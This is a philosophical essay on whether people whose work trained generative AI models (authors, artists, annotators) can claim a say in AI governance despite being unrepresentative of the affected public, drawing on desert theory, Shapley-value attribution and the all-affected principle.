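# Whether Contributors' Unrepresentativeness Undermines Their Claim to a Say in AI Governance

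## The objection and the claims it is aimed at

Generative AI models are computer systems that produce text, images, music or code on request. Companies build them out of material that people made. Authors wrote the books, programmers the software and volunteers the encyclopedia articles, and paid annotators supplied the labels and ratings that developers use to correct a model's answers. The word *contributor* covers all of these people, and anyone else whose work or labour went into a model. Some of them, and some researchers on their behalf, argue that having contributed earns them a say in the governance of the models: in what goes into a model, what it may do, and who settles such things. A *say* can be any recognised share in a decision, from a right to give an opinion up to a vote, a veto or sole control. A claim to a say, or to some other return such as money, is *contribution-based*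 when it rests on what the claimant put in. (Whether that makes it a matter of what people deserve or of what they are entitled to is a further dispute.)

A common objection is that contributors are not a representative sample of the people the models affect, and so have no right to decide for everyone else. This may defeat their claim to a say, or it may just replace one basis for having a say, contributing, with another, being affected.

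### How people's work enters a model

Most of the material goes in at the first stage, pre-training. A developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, images or code, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) lists the usual contents as Wikipedia, books, billions of Reddit comments and hundreds of terabytes of images, nearly all of it scraped from the public internet. LAION-5B, the collection behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, holds 5 billion pairs of images and captions. Some people influenced the data without making any of it. The developers of WebText, the dataset underlying OpenAI's GPT models, used the scores that Reddit users give one another's posts to choose what to include, so a person who only voted on posts slightly influenced the result. It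 isn't obvious that this makes her a contributor in any sense that could entitle her to something.

Later stages use less material and more deliberate labour. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train it towards the kind the raters preferred. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) describes the wider business of "data work" around these stages, in which workers filter hate speech, classify images and videos, and tag text, usually for an outsourcing company and often on precarious contracts.

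The route by which people contributed affects how easily they can press a claim. As Huang and Siddarth point out, much public web data is hard to trace to a particular owner. Feedback and fine-tuning data come from recruited people, so in principle a list of names exists. In practice, the annotators may not know where their work went, which makes it hard for them to demand a vote on the model they helped to build. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that one investigation found that Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which sells data to large technology companies.

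### Which decisions contributors could share

A *licensing decision* settles how developers may use contributors' works in training, and on what terms. In Britain, two licensing bodies, PLS for publishers and ALCS for authors, have announced a collective licence for AI use. The Express Tribune reports that it is to cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up texts while it composes an answer, and that it should help authors who lack the resources or leverage to negotiate with technology firms on their own. Contributors do not always make such decisions. The American Federation of Musicians, the union for musicians in the United States and Canada, is suing three record companies. In *Human Made Human Paid*, the union says the companies licensed their catalogues to the AI music platforms Suno and Udio and failed to pay the musicians.

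A *behaviour decision* determines how the finished model treats its users and third parties, including the values it expresses. Huang and Siddarth observed in 2023 that a small team generally chose a model's content filters with little outside participation. Their example was Galactica, a science model from Meta that filtered out legitimate research about race and AIDS. Such a filter could adversely affect people who had contributed no text.

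Some decisions are of both kinds. For example, whether a model may produce pictures in the style of a named living painter concerns both the terms on which the developer uses her work and what users can get from the product. Most decisions are easier to classify than this one.

How much say someone has is a separate question from which decision they have a say in. Someone whom a government or company *consults* gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that the British government's consultation on copyright and AI drew 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through an online portal. It found that 88% of the portal responses favoured licensing as the default rule, while only 3% backed the government's preferred option, which would have let developers use works unless the owner opted out. These percentages describe the people who chose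 to reply, not British creators as a whole. The responses were not binding. A *vote* counts towards the result, though the voter can lose. A *veto* lets its holder block an option but not pick the alternative. A group with *sole control* can decide without anyone else's agreement.

A novelist who can keep her own novel out of a training set holds a veto over one item, while a writers' association that could stop a company from training on any books would hold one over the whole licensing decision. Demands for the first kind are much more common.

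### What contributors and their allies ask for

Huang and Siddarth's paper is the clearest early proposal to trade contributions for a share in decisions. They suggest that developers offer an "ownership stake or governance rights" in return for human feedback. Users could rate a model's answers, or comment directly on its content filters, and receive something like shares in it. Experts could supply fine-tuning data. Organisations that hold sensitive records, such as records useful for medical diagnosis, could act as trustees for the people in them and pass benefits back to those people. A group of artists could jointly train an image model, govern it and make money from it, which would give them sole control. Huang and Siddarth leave the details to further research.

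Huang and Siddarth's offer of governance rights covers feedback, fine-tuning data and data from clearly defined groups, but it does not give votes to the millions of people whose text or pictures a developer scraped for pre-training. They ask whether developers owe those people something in return, and their other remedies are collective, such as rules under which companies would give good datasets back to the public. Their argument for governance rights is also largely practical. High-quality data is scarce, so the people who can provide it have bargaining power. This argument is closer to proposing a trade than to making a moral demand, although the two can support each other.

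Creators' organisations have mostly asked for payment and for control over their own work, rather than for a say in how AI models behave. In an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, dated 22 June 2026 in Music Business Worldwide (2026), the European Music Managers Alliance and allied groups of musicians, songwriters and managers complain that labels and publishers are negotiating AI deals while artists "are not being meaningfully consulted". The signatories want specific consent before anyone uses an artist's work, voice or likeness in connection with AI, with no default opt-ins and no penalty for refusing. This would give artists a veto over the use of their own work. They also want a fair share of the revenue and clear information about each deal. The letter's closing line, that the future of music "must be built with artists, songwriters and their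 representatives", suggests a broader role, but none of its specific demands is for a seat on a body that decides how a model behaves.

In this campaign, the word "say" has the same narrow meaning. Roberto Neri, chief executive of the British songwriters' body The Ivors Academy, wants songwriters to have "a meaningful say in how their work is used", according to MMF Aotearoa, the New Zealand managers' forum. The American Federation of Musicians makes a similar request under the slogan "consent, credit, and compensation". In its contract talks with the major labels, it seeks a right for musicians to approve or refuse the use of their music in AI training, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *'Human Made, Human Paid'*.

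The European Writers' Council, a federation of 55 writers' and translators' associations, goes further. In *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026), a submission to the European Parliament's culture committee dated 1 September, it demands payment, transparency and the freedom to say no. It also asks that people from the creative sectors be "active participants in AI governance, especially in relation to policies directly affecting them". This is a request for a share in decisions about public policy, and it does not mention votes. The wording suggests that writers should take part because the policies affect them. Elsewhere in the submission the council complains at length about works taken without permission, which is a grievance about contribution, but it does not base its request for a role in governance on that grievance.

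One demand from film and television concerns how AI systems behave. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists four priorities of the Creators Coalition on AI, including consent and pay for data, and "safeguards against misuse and deepfakes". Such safeguards would restrict what finished systems do to third parties, but asking for them is different from asking for a vote on the rules.

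Annotators supply the sort of data for which Huang and Siddarth would grant governance rights, but their organisations are fighting first for better pay and working conditions. Brookings describes unions of content moderators that fight for fair wages and safe conditions, and a Data Labelers Association in Kenya with similar aims. In *Organizing Across Borders*, the association's president, Joan Kinyua, writes that its members came together over "poor working conditions and systemic neglect", to defend their rights and to "create a different path for the AI industry". That last aim could include a share in decisions.

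Some people do, therefore, claim a say in AI governance on the basis of contribution, but the strong form of this claim is rarer than the public debate about AI and creators might suggest. Demands for payment and individual consent are common. Some also demand a collective share in governance, but they tend to be vague about how large that share should be and which decisions it should cover.

### The objection in three lines

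Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. A group's claim to a say in a decision is good only if the group represents the people whom the decision affects.
2. Contributors do not represent the people whom AI models affect.
3. So contributors' claim to a say in the governance of AI models is not good.

The conclusion follows if "represents" means the same thing in both premises, which it may not. A group can represent people by resembling them, as a good survey sample does, or by having their authority to act, as a lawyer does. The first premise is a moral principle about every group and every ground for a say, while the second is a factual claim about who contributors are, which researchers can measure.

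Positions similar to the first premise appear in serious published work. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separate the sharing of AI profits from the sharing of AI governance. Under profits, they mention compensation as a way to acknowledge human labour and creativity. Under governance, they discuss bringing democratic processes into decisions about AI, and they hold that the desirability of democratising AI depends on the interests and values of "those who will be impacted". They do not state the objection, but a reader could easily infer from this division that contributors should be paid and the affected public should decide. Huang and Siddarth apply a similar test to the people who set industry standards, who they say should be "broadly representative of different interests" so that established companies cannot capture the process. They attach no such condition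 to the governance rights they would give in return for data.

Neither pair of remarks implies that a group has a claim to a say only if it is representative. Someone can value representativeness in a decision-making body without thinking that every claim by an unrepresentative group fails.

The objection also fits some of the demands much better than others. A songwriter who refuses to let a company train on her songs represents only herself, and hardly anyone would call that a defect in her refusal. If the first premise applied to individuals as well as groups, no one could refuse anything that mattered to others, since no one person is a fair sample of a large public. So a defender of the objection should probably confine it to shared decisions. It then applies to the writers' request to take part in governance and to Huang and Siddarth's governance rights, but mostly not to individual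 consent. It still has some bearing on consent because, if enough songwriters refuse, the model gets worse at music or never appears, and that affects people who never wrote a song.

The objection's conclusion is also imprecise. Taken literally, it denies contributors every kind of say, even a right to comment, but many people who find the objection attractive may want only to deny them control. The conclusion also doesn't affect whatever say contributors have as members of the affected public.

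### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company trains a model on works by 1,000 living contributors, and the model affects 1,000,000 other people. Group A makes up 70% of the contributors and 15% of the other people. It could be any group, such as a language community or an age group, whose members tend to want different things from the model than other people do. The figures are all invented, and the gap between the two percentages is deliberately wide.

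| | Contributors | Other people affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Group A | 700 | 150,000 | 150,700 |
| Not in Group A | 300 | 850,000 | 850,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Share in Group A | 70% | 15% | about 15% |

A council must make two decisions. The licensing decision is whether the company may train its next model on the same 1,000 people's works, and for what fee. The behaviour decision is whether the model should give a verdict when a user asks about a contested moral question, or only set out the main positions.

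If only contributors elect the council, by simple majority, Group A can fill every seat whenever its members vote together. Those members then decide how the model talks about morality to a million other people, 85% of whom are outside the group. This outcome makes the objection persuasive. The 150,000 members of Group A who contributed nothing also did not choose the 700 who did, so even they have no guarantee that the council will represent them.

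If instead all 1,001,000 people vote, Group A's share of the electorate falls to about 15%, close to its share of the public. The contributors' share falls to about one vote in a thousand on both decisions, including the one about the use of their own works and the fee.

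## Contribution as the ground of a claim

People who put work into a model can argue in at least three ways that this earns them something. They can argue that they deserve it, that they are entitled to it because the work was theirs and a company used it without permission, or that the company owes them a fair return for a benefit they gave it. These arguments differ in who has a claim and in how easily the claim extends from money to a vote. Campaigners often make all of them at once, and they are easy to treat as one because a payment would go some way towards satisfying any of them.

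### What contributors deserve

Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation between a person, what she deserves and the basis on which she deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nkechi, who deserves promotion to full professor because of her outstanding scholarly contributions. The encyclopedia also lists similar cases collected by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a student deserves a high grade for writing a good paper and a researcher deserves gratitude for perfecting a serum against a disease. In each case the reward suits the basis, and perfecting the serum is no reason to conclude that the researcher should run the hospitals that use it.

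Contributors can appeal to the value of what they supplied, or to how unpleasant it was to supply. *Feinberg and Libertarians Desert* recounts Feinberg's view that income makes more sense as compensation for onerous work, such as garbage collection, than as a prize. Workers who filter hate speech for a living have a claim of this kind, and it doesn't depend on whether their particular labels improved the model much. A novelist who enjoyed writing her book would do better to appeal to its value.

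Brouwer and Mulligan argue that people can deserve payment for a socially valuable contribution even when it arose from "brute luck", meaning luck they did not choose to gamble on. If they are right, authors don't lose their claim just because most of them wrote with no thought of AI and a scraper happened to pick up their pages. However, the argument gives no claim to people who never had a chance to contribute.

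Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that a picture from an image generator is made by a collective, which may include the user, the people whose works trained the system and even the system itself. They think each member should get credit according to the nature and significance of its contribution. Their criteria include how much difference the contribution made, whether another would have done as well, how original it was, how much effort it took and how directly it shaped the result.

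Two of the contributors Khosrowi and colleagues invent show how much contributions can vary. Jamal is a digital artist who spent years developing a distinctive style, which a generator can now mimic only because his works were in its training data. Jimmy posted 27 ordinary pictures of his cat, which make no recognisable difference to any cat picture the generator produces. Khosrowi and colleagues regard Jamal as a co-creator, though a distant one, of pictures in his style. They think even this weak claim may entitle him to credit or to a request for his consent, since he might not want to collaborate with strangers whose values he doesn't share. But this claim applies only to particular outputs. Most people who use the generator never ask for anything in Jamal's style, and he may matter no more to their pictures than Jimmy does.

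### What contributors are entitled to

Entitlement depends on how someone came to hold a thing, so the person entitled to it may not be the person who deserves it most. In a footrace, the runner who crosses the line first is entitled to the trophy, even if a faster rival who pulled a muscle deserved it more.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke gave the classic account of how people come to own things. On his account, each person owns herself and therefore her labour, so when she works on something that nobody owns, she joins her labour to it and makes it hers. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) extends this to pictures. An artist works on materials that belong to everyone, such as ideas, stories and techniques, so she owns what she makes of them. A developer who trains on her pictures without permission is like a baker who steals a farmer's grain and makes a cake. The baker worked too, but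 he has no right to the cake because he had no right to the grain. Goetze means this as a moral argument. In 1991, the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that effort alone creates a right under American copyright law.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick turned the idea into a general theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his account, a person's holdings are just if she acquired them fairly from unowned materials, received them in a fair transfer, or got them back after an unjust taking. An author whose book a company took can therefore ask for the wrong to be put right. Nozick also rejected the view that being affected by a decision earns anyone a say in it.

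It is less clear that the novelist can ask for part of the model. Nozick asked whether, if he emptied a can of his own tomato juice into the sea so that it spread evenly, he would come to own the sea or would just have wasted his juice. A novel in a training set of trillions of words looks rather like the juice. Someone else put her novel there, which gives her a grievance that Nozick lacked, but it doesn't make the model hers. Goetze sets aside Nozick's doubts about mixing labour. The comparison with the baker may show that the baker has no right to the cake, but it doesn't show that the farmer can decide who eats it.

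The usual objection to Goetze's argument is that human artists routinely learn from one another's work without asking, so if training is theft, most art is too. Goetze replies that artists post their work on the understanding that others will look at it and learn from it. That understanding did not cover the mass collection of pictures for AI, so developers had to ask. Similarly, it is wrong to copy someone's notes in secret, even if good comes of it. Goetze also points to the effects of training. Locke let people take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A machine that can produce pictures very quickly may not leave enough work for illustrators, even though copying a picture leaves the original in place.

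In *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024), the philosopher E. Shoemaker accepts that the harm to artists is serious but denies that it resembles theft. He imagines a popular digital artist, David Davidson, whose style people can now imitate with the image generator Midjourney. Davidson complains that he will lose commissions, that he has lost control over what appears in his style (some of it advertises political causes he detests), and that Midjourney is free-riding on a style and an audience he built. The free-riding complaint is the closest to a contribution-based claim, because Davidson supplied an essential input and gets nothing while other people profit from it.

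Shoemaker answers that artists have never had a right to payment whenever someone benefits from their work. Such a right would work like a patent, which covers nearly every use of an invention, whereas copyright covers copying. Human artists would need licences for everything that influenced them, and the struggling ones would probably pay out more than they took in. A right limited to AI training would spare them, but Shoemaker finds nothing in the free-riding complaint that justifies singling out AI. The loss of commissions does set AI apart from an ordinary rival artist, but weavers also lost work to power looms, and that was not theft. He would rather see governments spend far more on the arts.

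Shoemaker relies partly on the claim that the finished software contains no copies of the pictures. This is slightly overstated, since computer scientists have got image models to produce near-duplicates of training pictures, although Goetze concedes that this is uncommon. Shoemaker's point about free-riding still holds, but it is a much weaker reply to Goetze's point about permission, because someone can wrong an artist by using her work in a way she never agreed to, whether or not he gains from it. Much therefore depends on what artists can reasonably be taken to have permitted when they put their pictures online.

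James McIntyre's "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026) looks for a right that would stop companies from training on people's work without stopping people from learning from it. McIntyre first considers giving authors patent-like control over the uses of their work. Other people could still learn from it, because their freedom of thought would normally outweigh the author's right, whereas an AI model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought to outweigh it. In the end he doubts that authorship gives anyone that much control, and he prefers an argument based on art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography, and the owner of a website can likewise admit human readers but forbid programs that collect training data.

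Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this gives the right to the site's owner, while most artists cannot tell a large platform what to do with its site. Some platforms also train models themselves. Meta has used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. By the same reasoning, Reddit could withhold the billions of comments on its site, but the people who wrote them could not. The gallery argument therefore does little for contributors, whatever its merits as an account of what website owners may do.

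Bozenhard's own proposal rests on "inspirational responsibility", the idea that people answer for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with the *Odyssey* and blame a plagiarist, but we can't sensibly praise or blame a model, so the rules may treat people and models differently. Bozenhard considers the objection that developers are people and chose the data, but suggests that responsibility might then be spread too widely to be useful. That answer seems weak, since it's usually easy to find out which company trained a model. He also leaves the question of what property right would follow for later work.

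### A fair return for a benefit

Someone can owe something in return for a benefit without having stolen anything. If an author's work helped a company make money, perhaps the company should share some of that money with the author, regardless of who owned the work.

The standard worry is that people don't owe anything for benefits they didn't ask for. As Nozick put it, you can't press a book on a stranger and then demand the price. Developers can't easily use this defence, because they sought out the material they used. A better objection is that people constantly benefit from one another without owing anything. A café may do well because it is next to a popular theatre, but it doesn't owe the theatre a share of its takings. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls the opposite assumption the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy, and warns that stronger copyright may serve a few powerful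 interests at the expense of more vulnerable creators. The American musicians' lawsuit over unpaid licence money suggests how this might happen.

Supporters of a fair return therefore need to explain why this benefit, unlike the café's, calls for payment. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) argue in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that AI systems can process so much work, and displace so many of the people who made it, that copyright holders should have a new right over training. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* presents this "learnright" as a seventh exclusive right to add to American copyright law. Companies would have to buy a licence before training, and the fees would keep creators in business. This partly answers Shoemaker's complaint that a right against AI alone would be arbitrary. However, it does so by appealing to the future supply of books and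 pictures, which is a reason to pay whoever will make the next ones, but not obviously a reason to repay people for what they have already done.

### A more representative set of contributors

None of these arguments depends on contributors being a fair sample. In the example of the 1,000 contributors, 70% belonged to Group A, compared with 15% of the other people whom the model affects. If people from outside Group A replaced 550 of its members, the group's share of contributors would fall to 15%, and the contributors would match the public almost exactly. A translator among the 150 remaining members would have put in the same effort as before. If the company took her translations without asking, or profits from them, that would still be true. Likewise, a contributor from outside Group A had no weaker claim when the group made up 70% of contributors.

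Each of these claims rests on what happened between one person and the people who used her work. Representativeness is a comparison between a whole group and some larger population, and the translator's argument does not refer to that population.

Nozick's attack on rival theories of justice helps to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates it with different ways to divide income among three people, A, B and C. In one, they get 12, 10 and 9. In another, they get 4, 22 and 13, which is less equal but has a higher total. Looking only at the numbers, someone who cares about equality would choose the first and someone who cares about total income would choose the second. But suppose that in the second division A is B's slave and C is the overseer. Anyone who chose without knowing this left out something essential. "70% against 15%"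 is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't show whether the company asked the translator's permission.

In *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), however, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that economic desert is more holistic than moral desert, so that what one person deserves depends more on how things stand with others. If so, the 550 replacements could affect how much the translator deserves. For instance, if fewer people now supply text in her language, her translations may be worth more to the model. But this effect comes from scarcity, not from how representative the contributors are. If Group A's share fell from 15% to 5%, the contributors would become less representative again, yet her translations might become even more valuable.

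### How to measure a contribution

The simplest way to measure what someone contributed is to train the model again without her work and see how much worse it gets. This method undervalues people whose contributions overlap. If two people each wrote a good manual for the same software, removing only one manual barely affects the model, so both people appear to have added very little.

The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, is a way round this. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order and take the average. For contributor *i* in a group *N* of *n* people, the formula is:

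φᵢ = Σ over every S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other contributors, possibly empty, |S| is the number of people in it, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on their work alone. The last bracket is the value *i* adds when she joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible arrival orders that put exactly those people before her.

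Suppose Nora and Omar wrote the two manuals and Petra rated the model's answers. A model trained on either manual alone is worth 30, and one trained on both is worth 36. Petra's ratings are worth nothing alone, but they raise the value to 60 with one manual and to 72 with both. The three people can arrive in six orders.

| Order of joining | Nora adds | Omar adds | Petra adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, Omar, Petra | 30 | 6 | 36 |
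| Nora, Petra, Omar | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Omar, Nora, Petra | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Omar, Petra, Nora | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Petra, Nora, Omar | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Petra, Omar, Nora | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 | 22 |

The three values add up to the full 72. Removing one person at a time would give 12 each for Nora and Omar and 36 for Petra, which reverses the ranking and leaves 12 unassigned. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, and we can't determine mathematically which one is fair. Because of the scarcity effect, Nora's value would rise from 25 to 45 if Omar had never written his manual, though she would have done nothing different.

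Someone also has to decide what v measures. It could be revenue or a score on some test, and a cooking test would give both software manuals a value of zero. This complicates any plan to allocate votes by measured contribution, because whoever picks the test has already made a large decision about the model.

The exact formula needs a separate model for every possible set of contributors. For three people that means eight sets, counting the empty one. For 1,000 people, the number of sets has 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou, who proposed the Shapley value for training data in *Data Shapley* (2019), estimated it from a sample of the orders in which data could be added, but that still takes a great many training runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids retraining by estimating what each piece of data adds at each step of a single run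 and summing the results, with little extra computation. The researchers tested the method on language models that were small by commercial standards.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also from 2025, Chang and colleagues used a related method at a larger scale, searching more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. These passages often did not state the fact in question, and an ordinary text search was better at finding the ones that did. So the writer a reader would credit for a fact may not be the one who gets a high influence score.

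Developers can use such methods to estimate which documents or datasets helped most with a given test. In 2026, the methods are of little use to an author outside the company unless it gives her access to its model and training data, and even then the estimate would depend on the test. These limits need not prevent the company from paying authors, since a flat fee per book requires no measurement, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to weight votes by contribution.

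### From reward to authority

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what Nora's 25 should entitle her to. It is easy to imagine giving her a share of the revenue, but a share of the decisions is a different kind of return. A defender of the objection could accept everything so far and still deny that contributors should get a share of the decisions.

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle discusses the oligarchs' view that whoever contributes more wealth should have more power. If people formed cities for the sake of property, he thinks, the oligarchs would have a point, since someone who put in one mina out of a hundred shouldn't get the same share as whoever put in the rest. But a city exists so that people can live well, so the larger share should go to those who contribute most to that. Aristotle accepts that power should depend on contribution but disagrees with the oligarchs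 about what counts as a contribution. Applied to AI, his argument would make contributors' claims depend on what a model is for. If it exists to make money, the investors look like the main contributors, and if it exists to inform people, Wikipedia's editors have a better case. Later in the same book, Aristotle remarks that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook. This counts against giving an author the final say on how a model treats its users.

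In July 1789, the French revolutionary Emmanuel Sieyès explicitly compared citizens to shareholders in a business. He wrote that everyone should enjoy the protection of the law, but that only those who contribute to the public establishment are the true shareholders in the great social enterprise, and only they should be active citizens. That December, the National Assembly required active citizens to pay direct tax worth at least three days' wages. Contributors to AI might be wary of this precedent. Women could not vote however much they paid or worked, and neither could labourers who had helped to build the country but were too poor to pay the tax. Whoever defines "contribution" can exclude people, and could easily exclude low-paid annotators.

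John Stuart Mill's version is narrower and easier to defend today. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that only people who pay taxes should elect the assembly that sets them, because everyone else would be voting to spend other people's money. He also wanted even the poorest to pay a small direct tax, so that this rule would not exclude them. His reasoning applies well to licensing decisions. In the example of the council, if all 1,001,000 people vote on the fee for works by 1,000 of them, nearly everyone has a motive to set it at zero. But his reasoning has little bearing on whether a model should give its opinion on contested moral questions.

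In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued against the belief that shareholders have a natural right to govern a company because they own it. He thought it a very long leap from a person's right to the shirt on her back to a right to own shares in IBM, with all the control that comes with them. A right to property does not include a right to govern other people. In Dahl's view, people who have to obey an association's rules should have an equal part in making them, whether the association is a firm or a state. On this view, even a novelist with undisputed rights in her novel would have no authority over the people who use a model that learned from it.

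Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) discusses the town that George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built near Chicago for his workers in the 1880s. Pullman planned the town, paid for it, owned all of it and ran it as he pleased. Few people have contributed more to any town. Yet the Illinois Supreme Court ordered his company to sell the parts it did not need for manufacturing. Walzer agrees that owning a town should not make anyone its ruler, and he asks why owning a factory should. In his view, Pullman's vision, risk and money can earn him a profit, but not the right to govern the people who live or work in what he built.

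Dahl and Walzer were both writing about people who had to obey. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday does not obey it and can switch to another, so contributors could reply that they aren't asking to rule anyone. That reply is reasonable for a chatbot with plenty of competitors, but less so when an employer or a government office uses the model to make decisions about people who can't opt out. Neither Dahl's nor Walzer's argument counts against a right to refuse the use of one's own work, since an artist who refuses is not governing anyone.

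Khosrowi and colleagues allow that an image generator can deserve more credit for a picture than a user who typed "cat on a mat" and accepted whatever came out. If credit brought authority, the generator would be entitled to a say in its own governance. Most people would take this as a sign that credit and authority are separate.

### Developers and investors contribute too

Engineers designed the models, and investors paid for the computers. If contribution earns a say, they have earned one too, perhaps a larger one than the writers. If the developer is added to the example of the manuals as a fourth party, without whom nobody's work produces anything, the Shapley formula gives the developer 36 of the 72, Petra 14, and Nora and Omar 11 each. If votes followed these values, the developer would hold half of them and could win any decision with one ally, so the principle would put the company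 in charge even if contributors had adopted it to check the company's power.

The copyright blog Copyhype uses the same facts to defend authors. It argues that since nobody doubts that AI engineers, chip makers and power companies should be paid, it is strange to treat authors as the one group with no right to negotiate. This is a good argument for paying authors, but it doesn't show that they should vote on how the model answers moral questions, since nobody thinks the power company should.

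Contributors could answer the worry with Goetze's example of a baker who has no right to the cake he made because he stole the grain. Likewise, if the company took the works without permission, it can't set its own labour against the authors' claim. This reply is right in such cases, but it doesn't help Petra, who agreed to rate answers for a wage, or authors who sold a licence. Contributors could also point out that engineers and investors agreed to their terms and the authors did not, so the authors are still owed something. That is true of many authors, but the company could pay them what it owes in money.

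Khosrowi and colleagues think developers' contributions are usually too indirect to make them co-creators of a particular picture. If contributors also borrowed this argument, it would work against them, because a council would govern the model, and nobody shaped the model more directly than its developers.

Another reply is to treat contribution as a condition of entry, as Sieyès did, and give everyone who meets it a single vote. If the company's engineers and investors numbered 200, the 1,000 contributors could outvote them. But contribution doesn't explain why votes should be equal when contributions are not. To justify equal votes, contributors would have to appeal to everyone's equal standing, and the million people who contributed nothing could do the same.

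The most promising reply is a weaker claim, that an artist who has a right to refuse can also set conditions. David Davidson could let Midjourney train on his pictures provided that nobody could use it to make political posters in his style, and a union of illustrators could demand the same for all its members. This would give them some influence over how the model behaves without requiring the claim that contributing entitles them to govern it. Their influence would depend on how much the company wanted the pictures. Jamal might get a good deal, but Jimmy, with his 27 photographs of Mr Snuggles, would probably have to take whatever the company offered.

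## Being affected as the ground of a claim

Jimmy's photographs get him little because the company can easily do without them. On the affected-interests principle, that wouldn't count against him, because people should have a say in a decision because it affects their interests, whether or not anybody needs something from them. In bargaining, by contrast, the side with more at stake usually has less power, partly because its alternatives are worse, according to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, as reported in Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024). An author who needs a licence fee for the rent will sign a worse contract than one who doesn't.

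An early form of the principle appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, which held that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Modern discussions often start from Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone whom a government's decisions affect "should have the right to participate in that government". Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. A city's decisions about schools and zoning affect different residents, so each might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might be due more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections.

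### Three strengths of the principle

Dahl's 1970 sentence is about whom to let in. It leaves open whether to keep anyone out. There are three positions to separate:

1. The inclusive version: if a decision affects someone's interests, she should have a say in it.
2. The exclusive version: someone should have a say in a decision only if it affects her interests.
3. The strict version: someone should have a say in a decision if it affects her interests, and only then.

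Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, adopt the strict version, using the words "if and only if". Dahl accepted the exclusive version too. Frazer's *Including the Unaffected* quotes him as insisting that people have no justified claim to inclusion when a decision doesn't significantly affect their interests.

Suppose Petra, who rated answers for the model in the earlier example, has been paid, doesn't use the model, and lives where nobody uses it on her. The company must decide whether the model should give verdicts on contested moral questions. On the inclusive version, the million people who use the model should have a say, but this doesn't settle whether Petra should, so she can still argue that her ratings earned her a vote. On the exclusive and strict versions, she has no claim, however much she contributed. Anyone who wants to rule out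 a claim based on contribution alone therefore needs the exclusive or the strict version, and both need more defense than the familiar idea that people should have a say in what affects them.

Whether people like Petra may vote could matter in practice, because she may have firm opinions about how a model she helped to correct ought to behave. Two predictions about voters with nothing at stake therefore don't fit her. According to Frazer, the political theorist Robert Goodin considers the "and only" superfluous because such people would vote at random and cancel one another out. Frederick Whelan, another theorist, expected them to stay at home.

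Firm opinions might be enough to make a contributor an affected person. Frazer counts people as affected if they have either interests at stake or preferences they formed in advance. By that definition, almost any contributor who cared enough to ask for a vote would be affected, and the exclusive version would shut out very few of them. Most supporters of the principle want a tighter definition, on which an opinion about a decision is not an interest in it, and the objection to contributors depends on that tighter definition too.

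Frazer would like to bring unaffected people into politics. Courts already depend on them, since a judge must have no stake in the case, and he thinks lawmaking could benefit from the same impartiality. But he gives unaffected people no right to take part, so the people with a stake would have to agree to include them. An annotator with no stake in the model might be a good choice, but so might an unaffected person who never worked on it.

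### Whose interests, and whose decisions

Applying the principle requires knowing whom a decision affects, which may depend on the outcome. A company that trains a model on Portuguese novels affects Portuguese novelists, but if it drops the idea, it may affect hardly anybody. Whether it drops the idea may in turn depend on who votes. Because of this circularity, Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote. In practice, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, treats this expansive reading as the only coherent one, but adds that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose.

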